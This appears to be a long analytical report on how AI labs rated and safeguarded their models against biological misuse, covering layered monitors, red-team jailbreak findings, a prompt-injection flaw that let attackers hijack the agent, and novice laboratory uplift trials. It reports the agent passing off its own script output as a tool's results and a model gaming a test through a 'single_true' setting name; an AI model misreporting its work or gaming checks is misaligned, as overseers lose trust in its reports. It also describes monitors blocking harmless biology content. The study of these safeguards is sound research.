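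OpenAI also repeated its study of new weapons with experts from Signature Science. They found that the agent could combine published work but gave no significant help in designing new, workable and dangerous threats. The agent did no better than o3 on AI research tasks, and OpenAI kept it below High for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### What the agent did better

The clearest improvement was in finding and combining information. Eight members of SecureBio used a helpful-only version of the agent and found it better than o3 on tasks that needed several sources and about as good on other tasks. According to OpenAI, the testers thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to someone planning harm.

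SecureBio selected ten questions from World-Class Biology, a very difficult test written by experienced biologists. Answering them depended mainly on searching the literature thoroughly, and some answers appeared in only one publication. The agent got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

The sample is small. If each question had a 15% chance of a correct answer, luck alone would produce four or more correct answers about once in 20 attempts. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a model with different weaknesses would probably have done better on them even if it were no more capable overall. The result fits the agent's design, but it is weak evidence of how large the improvement was.

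SecureBio gave the agent 25 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, 15 that o3 usually failed and ten easier ones. The agent answered the easier ones and failed the hard ones, just as o3 had. During two other tests, the agent apparently stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on both, but the lower scores probably reflect a fault in the product more than the model's knowledge.

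The agent also had mixed results on SecureBio's practical tasks. It wrote nearly perfect code for designing DNA fragments and partly succeeded at a task about bypassing a control on access to pathogens. But it could not install a protein-design tool, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the tool's. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

Two virologists from SecureBio then questioned the agent for about ten hours. It gave more accurate references and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also handle multi-part requests covering background, experimental design, procedures and practical help in one conversation. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time would not measure much of this benefit.

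OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours with a helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on questions about biology and laboratory procedures, but did worse when it had to use tools, partly because of technical faults and incomplete answers.

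The experts thought the agent could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, and might reduce days of research to minutes. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. The agent also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

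Taken literally, this is evidence that the agent had not yet reached High, because OpenAI's definition concerns novices and the experts expected other people to benefit most. Their warning about a persistent novice is harder to dismiss, because seven people working for a few hours could not find out what such a person might achieve over several months.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the risk was "very real". Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on scarce knowledge and laboratory skill. He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

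### Adding up small improvements

OpenAI based its decision on the agent's modest improvement over models that were already "on the cusp" of High. It argued that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but several together could take a model over the threshold.

This reasoning is sound. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so the total increase since then matters even when the latest increase is small.

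But the argument also applies to o3. For o3 to be safely below High and the agent possibly above it, the threshold had to lie in the narrow gap between them, and none of OpenAI's tests could locate it that precisely. As an invented example, suppose o3's ability is 70 on some scale, the agent's is 72, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 90. There is then a 33% chance that o3 has reached the threshold and a 40% chance that the agent has. If a 40% chance justifies precautions, it is hard to see why a 33% chance would not.

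OpenAI could answer that the agent's research skills were a real change that its benchmarks did not capture, and SecureBio's findings partly support this. However, deep research had been using an early version of o3 to search the web and combine sources since February, and SecureBio's published comparison was with o3 rather than deep research.

OpenAI's rating of its next major model, GPT-5, weakens that answer further. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High on the same precautionary grounds. Yet SecureBio found the helpful-only GPT-5 broadly similar to the helpful-only o3. The standard version of GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while o3 scored 42.0%, and o3 still had the best score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions. Given these results, if GPT-5 needed a High rating as a precaution, o3 needed one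 too.

OpenAI did not revise o3's rating in the agent's system card, and it labelled the smaller o4-mini as not High. o3 already had early versions of the new safeguards, so the two models' protections differed less than their ratings suggest. But OpenAI did not have to show that o3's safeguards were sufficient. On a set of difficult prompts, o3 without its monitors responded safely 82.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the agent.

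The decision also left unclear what evidence would have led OpenAI to rate o3 High. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman had asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. Without such an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI raised the agent's rating because the model had changed or because the company had become more cautious. The published evidence points mostly to greater caution.

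### The safeguards

The High rating required a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI summarized in the system card. The Safety Advisory Group, which had recommended the rating, judged the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI began by working with biosecurity experts to describe how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, and to identify steps where AI could help most and where failure would stop or badly delay the attacker. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It also chose to guard against the model helping experts with known threats, although its definition of High covers only help to novices.

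The company then divided biological content into three main groups. The most dangerous was content that helps people make weapons and has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content was detailed help with designing, modifying, growing or spreading organisms that reproduce themselves. General scientific explanations were low risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with dual-use work.

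Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI used monitors as well as refusals. A fast classifier checked whether content was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model categorized it and determined whether the user could see it. These monitors covered all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers.

Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for users who were trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI could ban them, try to stop them returning under other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. An attacker who needs months of help would therefore have to avoid detection for that whole time.

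OpenAI expected some attacks to succeed, so it searched social media and its own traffic for new jailbreaks. It also set up a bug bounty that paid selected researchers for universal jailbreaks. It was building a trusted access programme for legitimate scientists. Approved organisations in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers on dual-use biology, but the system would still block help with weapons.

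### How much protection the layers give together

OpenAI published separate results for the main layers. The model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts from attackers with relevant PhDs. The topic classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor recognised 83.8% of dangerous content in a set of hard examples.

Suppose these rates all applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently. The share of prompts that led to an unsafe answer reaching the user would be:

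$$(1 - 0.879) \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 0.024$$

Out of 1,000 prompts, the model would give 121 unsafe answers. The topic classifier would send about 116 of them to the reasoning monitor, which would block about 97. The other 24 unsafe answers would reach the user, so the combined protection would be 97.6%.

The layers do not fail independently, though. A prompt that disguises a question about viruses as something harmless might get past both the model and the topic classifier, and the reasoning monitor checks only what the topic classifier flags. The published rates are compatible with combined protection anywhere from 87.9%, if the monitors miss all 121 unsafe answers, to 100%, if they catch them all.

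OpenAI later tried to reduce this overlap. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to handle dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers in order "to decorrelate our safeguards".

The rates also came from different tests. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on content resembling everyday traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so 83.8% probably understates how well the monitor handles simpler attacks. The model alone also scored higher, at 96.9%, on risky prompts resembling real use. The 97.6% is therefore only an illustration, and OpenAI did not publish a measured rate for the whole system.

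Even a 2.4% failure rate would be significant against a persistent attacker, who would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. But a single answer is not much use to someone who needs dozens, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

ChatGPT Agent's monitors also blocked harmless biology content. About 35% of the content the reasoning monitor flagged in the hard test was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false positives because it wanted to catch as much dangerous content as possible.

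### Attacks on the safeguards before release

OpenAI had 16 people with relevant PhDs attack early versions of the system. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each of these cases, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It did not say how many cases fell into each group.

OpenAI also used two days of these attacks to test its process for banning users. Every active tester went into a queue for human review, and staff banned all the accounts. This shows the process could work, but unlike real attackers, the testers had little reason to work slowly or hide what they were doing.

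FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three weaknesses that let it get past some of the layers but not all. It warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. Still, FAR.AI thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a similar way.

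The UK AI Security Institute did the most thorough outside testing, beginning in May 2025 with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more tests.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives more detail about the collaboration, which continued until GPT-5's release in August. The institute used helpful-only models, read the monitor's chain of thought and worked with account bans switched off. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others revealed faults in the product's setup that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass the monitors.

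The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of its testing, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. The institute had much better access than METR had with o3, and its work led to specific repairs. But because it was testing the safeguards, its work did not settle whether the model should be rated High for biology.

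The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the agent's general security in July. It found two flaws that an attacker could combine with hidden instructions to the agent to control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were unrelated to biology, but they show that the agent's new tools also gave attackers new ways to attack.

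### A quiz for novices

OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped people without biology training. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in other sciences, technology or mathematics. Each took two one-hour written quizzes about making biological agents, one with ordinary web search and one with ChatGPT Agent as well. OpenAI reported these average scores:

| Quiz topic | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
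|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are good evidence that the agent did not have an effect that large, but a smaller benefit is possible, especially on the abrin quiz.

Participants used the protected product, so the quiz does not show how much the model could have helped without safeguards. OpenAI cited the quiz as a reason to believe that people could not collect dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions. It is poor evidence for that, because it lasted one hour and OpenAI thought an attacker would need weeks or months.

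### Approval and doubts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence, publishing details of its safeguards and inviting outsiders to attack them. She also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access and how quickly it would notice misuse. She thought the real test would be how the protections worked in the months after release.

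*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a post on his blog AI Lab Watch, describes a more basic change in how companies argue that their models are safe. Until May 2025, they argued that the models lacked dangerous abilities. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology, so their case for safety depended on blocking misuse and preventing theft of the weights.

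He thought OpenAI had published a reasonable plan against misuse and decent evidence that it was fairly robust, though not a complete argument that the system was safe. He was much less satisfied with the company's security. OpenAI listed access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and internal security teams, but did not say which kinds of attacker these would stop. It also did not say outright that it met its own security standard for High models.

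Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2 on a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. He thought level 3 was appropriate for models like this because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. OpenAI had published too little for anyone outside the company to make a much better estimate. Anthropic had at least named the groups that its ASL-3 security was meant to stop.

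This gap matters because a thief would not face the monitors or the bans, and could remove the agent's own refusals with further training.

### Biology ratings since ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI kept the High rating for its later leading models. For GPT-5, it reused the agent's monitors without retesting them. In the card, OpenAI said that the UK institute had found one jailbreak that got past every layer and that a fix was still in progress. OpenAI expected that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered enough warnings to be banned.

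GPT-5 was also the first model rated High that OpenAI let outside developers build into their own products. OpenAI might not know which of a developer's customers had sent a dangerous request, so it gave developers a way to label individual users. It could then block one person without cutting off the whole product.

In 2026 OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in biology. It gave new versions of Sol and Luna the same rating in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The company also made GPT-Rosalind, a model specifically for biology, which OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) dates to April. OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind for work such as detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures, under a programme described in its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

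OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as High in biology but below Critical. For each test, OpenAI published the score that would suggest a High rating, which it had not done for o3 or ChatGPT Agent. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on Astra's scores by counting each refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score suggesting High | Astra's score | Upper limit |
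|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold, although tacit knowledge passed only under the generous assumption about refusals. It called the High rating precautionary and wrote that laboratory studies might eventually change it. o3's 2025 virology score of 42.0% was already above the 2026 threshold, but the model would have fallen short on ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge.

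Critical ability includes being able to help an expert design a highly dangerous new threat. To check for it, OpenAI used four tests of whether Astra could predict the results of biological experiments, such as how changing a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI said most of these thresholds were difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

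SecureBio's results were less reassuring. Astra's score on the Virology Capabilities Test was the highest SecureBio had seen. A helpful-only version of Astra also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading DNA suppliers' safety checks, although SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice.

OpenAI also retired two older tests for Critical. In one, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that only one would bind, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true".

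## What laboratory trials with novices have shown

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic judged their models' biological risks from written tests, planning exercises and expert opinion. Researchers have since published two studies in which people with little or no laboratory experience did laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the larger study, of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many people completed the main tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

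### The Los Alamos pilot

The earlier study came from the collaboration with Los Alamos National Laboratory that OpenAI had mentioned in o1-preview's system card. When OpenAI announced the work, it pointed out that writing down a procedure is much easier than performing it correctly with real samples. It also suggested that a beginner could show GPT-4o the equipment through a camera and ask for help.

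*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and five used the internet and o1. They tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, over about three days. Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, and one of the five without it did. The paper reports that the totals rose to four with o1 and three without it after a second attempt, but its description of the second attempts implies only two without it.

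The trial had too few people to give a good estimate of any benefit. If o1 had made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still have occurred by chance about one time in four. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more people would have been statistically significant. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers wrote only that the results were consistent with uplift, but Los Alamos National Laboratory went further in its own account, stating that the findings show ways AI can uplift novices' skills.

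The researchers' observations were more useful than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, as OpenAI had suggested, but they found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Using o1 with deep research seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

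The task also proved too easy. If most people succeed without a model, there is little room for the model to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommended tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish.

### The Active Site trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. One of its two senior authors was Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's September 2024 tests and had since joined METR. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI and Anthropic helped found. Active Site consulted the funders on the design but did not give them control of it.

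*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which Active Site randomly gave 77 people access to AI models and the internet, and 76 people access to the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

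The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus used to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

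The group with models could use any leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers turned off. The choices included o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August. Active Site blocked all language models for the other group, including the AI summaries in search engines. This comparison is close to the baselines for uplift in OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules.

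| Measure | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

The cell culture task provides the best evidence that models helped. Participants with access to models completed it about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was significant only among participants who attended regularly, and because the researchers compared several tasks, one significant result could be due to chance.

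Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also measured how far each person got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, all except final completion of the DNA assembly. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They concluded that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their completion of complex procedures.

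### What the trial could have detected

When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. The actual rates were far lower, which made a difference between the groups much harder to detect. Hong and colleagues state the trial's sensitivity as odds ratios. If $p_0$ is the success rate without models and $k$ is the odds ratio, the success rate with models is:

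$$p_1 = \frac{k\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + k\,p_0}$$

The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3). It would therefore probably have missed a near-doubling. The interval for the main result also includes a ratio of 2.15, the relative increase that the researchers had planned for.

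The trial is more conclusive about the absolute success rate. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for similar people under the same conditions is unlikely to be above about 13%. This makes the 40.4% in the original plan very implausible for mid-2025 models.

It also contradicts what most specialists expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

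### Why written scores and laboratory results differ

Models help novices much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models answered about 17% of questions correctly across several tests, compared with about 5% for novices with the internet alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the virologists' average of 22.1%, while those with the internet alone scored 5.1%. Yet Active Site's participants rarely managed to produce a virus in the laboratory.

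One reason is that lab work takes physical skill. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. But physical skill does not explain everything. Active Site had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

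A novice also has to know what to ask. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Even much newer models can depend on a good question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Novices would often be unable to give the hints that an experienced scientist could.

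Novices are also less likely to notice when a model is wrong. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of Active Site's records. They looked at how people with models chose the pieces of DNA to assemble, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and used those in the laboratory. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

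Among people who chose correctly, the success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) overall. These people may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Still, the models' bad advice clearly contributed to the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

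A failed experiment can also take days, whereas a model can answer a written question in seconds. In the laboratory, a single weak step can hide an improvement in another step. Suppose half of all novices find the right plan and 10% of those can carry it out, so 5% succeed overall. A model that gave everyone the right plan would raise the score on a written test from 50% to 100%, but success in the laboratory only from 5% to 10%. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably not detect that increase.

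Models may already be more useful to trained people than to novices. In a project by OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a DNA-cloning procedure over several rounds of experiments. Human scientists did the laboratory work and reported the results to the model, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). This shows that GPT-5's advice could work in practice when a skilled person followed it, but not what the model could do for a novice.

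### More worrying results from the UK

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute described some of its own studies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, and that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

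The finding about written procedures fits the other evidence that models help a great deal with planning. The finding about laboratory tasks shows that success is possible, but not how much the model contributed to it. Five people in Active Site's internet group also completed all three core tasks.

### Why the null result does not rule out the danger

A test can rule out a danger only if it is easier than the feared task and the model clearly fails it. Active Site's trial was easier than making a weapon in several ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately. The DNA assembly was also simpler than it often is in practice.

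But participants also faced limits that an attacker would not. They had eight weeks, while Anthropic's threat model allows an attacker up to a year. They could not study between sessions or ask another person for help, and they had only four hours of training in using AI models. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Active Site's trial also did not show that the models add little. A result that is not statistically significant is not enough to show that. Researchers would have to set a limit in advance and find that the whole plausible range of uplift is below it. The top of Active Site's range, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 times uplift that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its planning trial for Opus 4. But Anthropic set that limit for scores on written plans, which are not comparable with success rates in a laboratory.

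If models made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded, a standard approximation suggests that a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is six times the size of Active Site's trial. Even a trial that large could miss help that reached only a few people. If a model enabled one extra novice in every 100 to succeed, that would add less than one success in a group of 77.

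### Were the 2025 precautions excessive?

The trial suggests that many people overestimated how much mid-2025 models could help an ordinary novice. It is unusually relevant because participants used Opus 4 itself, without its classifiers. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

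The result also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that o1 could not replace laboratory skill, and to its decision to rate o3 below High. It gives less support to the reasoning behind the o1 claim, because many novices learned a hands-on technique without AI, and some failures in DNA assembly came from bad advice, which better models can correct. The trial cannot show whether Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards than o3, because participants could switch freely between the two.

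But both companies had acted because they could not rule out the danger, and they could not have ruled it out even with the trial's results. Hong and colleagues also published those results too late to inform the release decisions, in February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.

In lessons from the trial published by METR (2026), Righetti wrote that four people worked on it full time for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. He argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop. His argument is convincing, and it means the precautions of 2025 may have been right even if the models were less dangerous than the companies feared.

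But precaution cannot justify keeping a High rating forever. If a company keeps the rating whenever the evidence is uncertain, no trial it can afford is likely to change the rating. Companies could avoid this by stating in advance which laboratory results would lead them to relax or strengthen their safeguards.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Before the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, the median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when they assumed that a repeat had found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them.

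Righetti proposed running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of written tests that includes ProtocolQA. Righetti thought the main obstacle was finding people who could run such trials well. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

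His proposal depends on a company being able to strengthen its safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because their leading models run on computers they control. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot, so it would need the results before release.

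## Capability growth compared with testing, safeguards and law

Righetti's plan for regular laboratory trials works only if companies' safeguards can catch up with their models. Keeping pace with capability growth can also mean that tests still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, or that someone outside the company can delay a release. A company may meet one of these conditions without the others, for example by having good safeguards that no outsider could have made it adopt.

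### Growth in time horizons

METR's time horizons put o1, o3 and their successors on one scale. The estimates below all use Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of METR's tasks. Because they measure software work, they show only the general pace of improvement, not the weapons-related capabilities that the companies rated.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Company's decision on weapons risk |
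|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 1 minute | Low |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes | 3 minutes | Medium |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6 minutes | Medium |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 24 minutes | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 17 minutes | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | High, as a precaution |
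| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | ASL-3 |

The time horizon more than tripled in the 132 days between o1 and o3, yet OpenAI's rules did not require it to prove its safeguards were adequate for either model. Anthropic adopted stronger protections five weeks after o3's release, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High three months after that release, so the safeguards lagged by months.

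After that, the labels stayed the same as the models improved. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon seven times as long as Claude Opus 4's but stayed in the same tier. This is less alarming than it looks, because the next tier concerned different abilities, such as designing new weapons, and Anthropic could improve its classifiers without changing the label.

METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the doubling time is $d$ days, horizons grow over $t$ days by a factor of:

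$$G = 2^{t/d}$$

METR's new set of tasks implies about fivefold growth over the 308 days between the releases of o1-preview and ChatGPT Agent. The older set gave a doubling time of 165 days, or growth of about 3.6 times over the same period. The trend is steeper on the new tasks because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

By the same formula, horizons grow by only about 8% during a two-week test, so a short test may be shallow, but its results are still current when it ends. Active Site's laboratory trial began in June 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, enough time for horizons to more than triple. California's law on the most advanced models took effect 476 days after o1-preview's release, enough time for about twelvefold growth.

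### A jump or a steep rise

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models brought a sudden improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight possible growth curves predicted later results on four measures of ability. On three measures, including METR's horizons, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast.

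A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. For the remaining three measures, several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the best one. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

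METR's individual estimates show no clear jump at o1-preview. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month later without the new reasoning training, had a time horizon of 20 minutes, compared with 19 for o1-preview. The June 2024 version of Sonnet had already reached 11 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI in the range that includes all of these models, which makes the early gains look larger than they were. The later rise from 38 minutes to two hours is better evidence of a real change in ability.

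Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to any claim about jumps, which is that AI ability has no scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Researchers would need such a scale to say that one model was a big leap and another a small step. A chart of horizons in hours makes nearly all progress look recent, while a chart of the same horizons in doublings makes it look steady.

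Planners can still reasonably use the doublings to estimate roughly how long a task the next model will manage. On that measure, ability rose steeply and fairly continuously, probably faster from 2024 onwards, so OpenAI and Anthropic had some warning. In February 2025 OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach the High level in biology, and Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it tested Claude Opus 4.

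### What a saturated test can still show

A rule-out test is useful only while some models fail it. Suppose that every dangerous model passes a test, and that a share $s$ of safe models passes it too. After a pass, the odds that the model is dangerous are:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1}{s}$$

In a hypothetical example, testers think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and every dangerous model passes their test. If only 10% of safe models also pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to about 71%. If 95% of safe models pass, it raises the chance only to about 21%, so the testers learn almost nothing. OpenAI's virology questions came close to the second case, since even GPT-4o beat the human average on them.

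In biology, OpenAI's tests had reached this point by the time of o3, and Anthropic had much the same problem with Claude Opus 4. Tests of AI research ability remained useful for longer. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 clearly fell short on Anthropic's software problems. According to a forum post by wunan, Anthropic said in a later system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The card also reported that the model's heaviest users at Anthropic typically thought it doubled their output. Wunan doubted that figure because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

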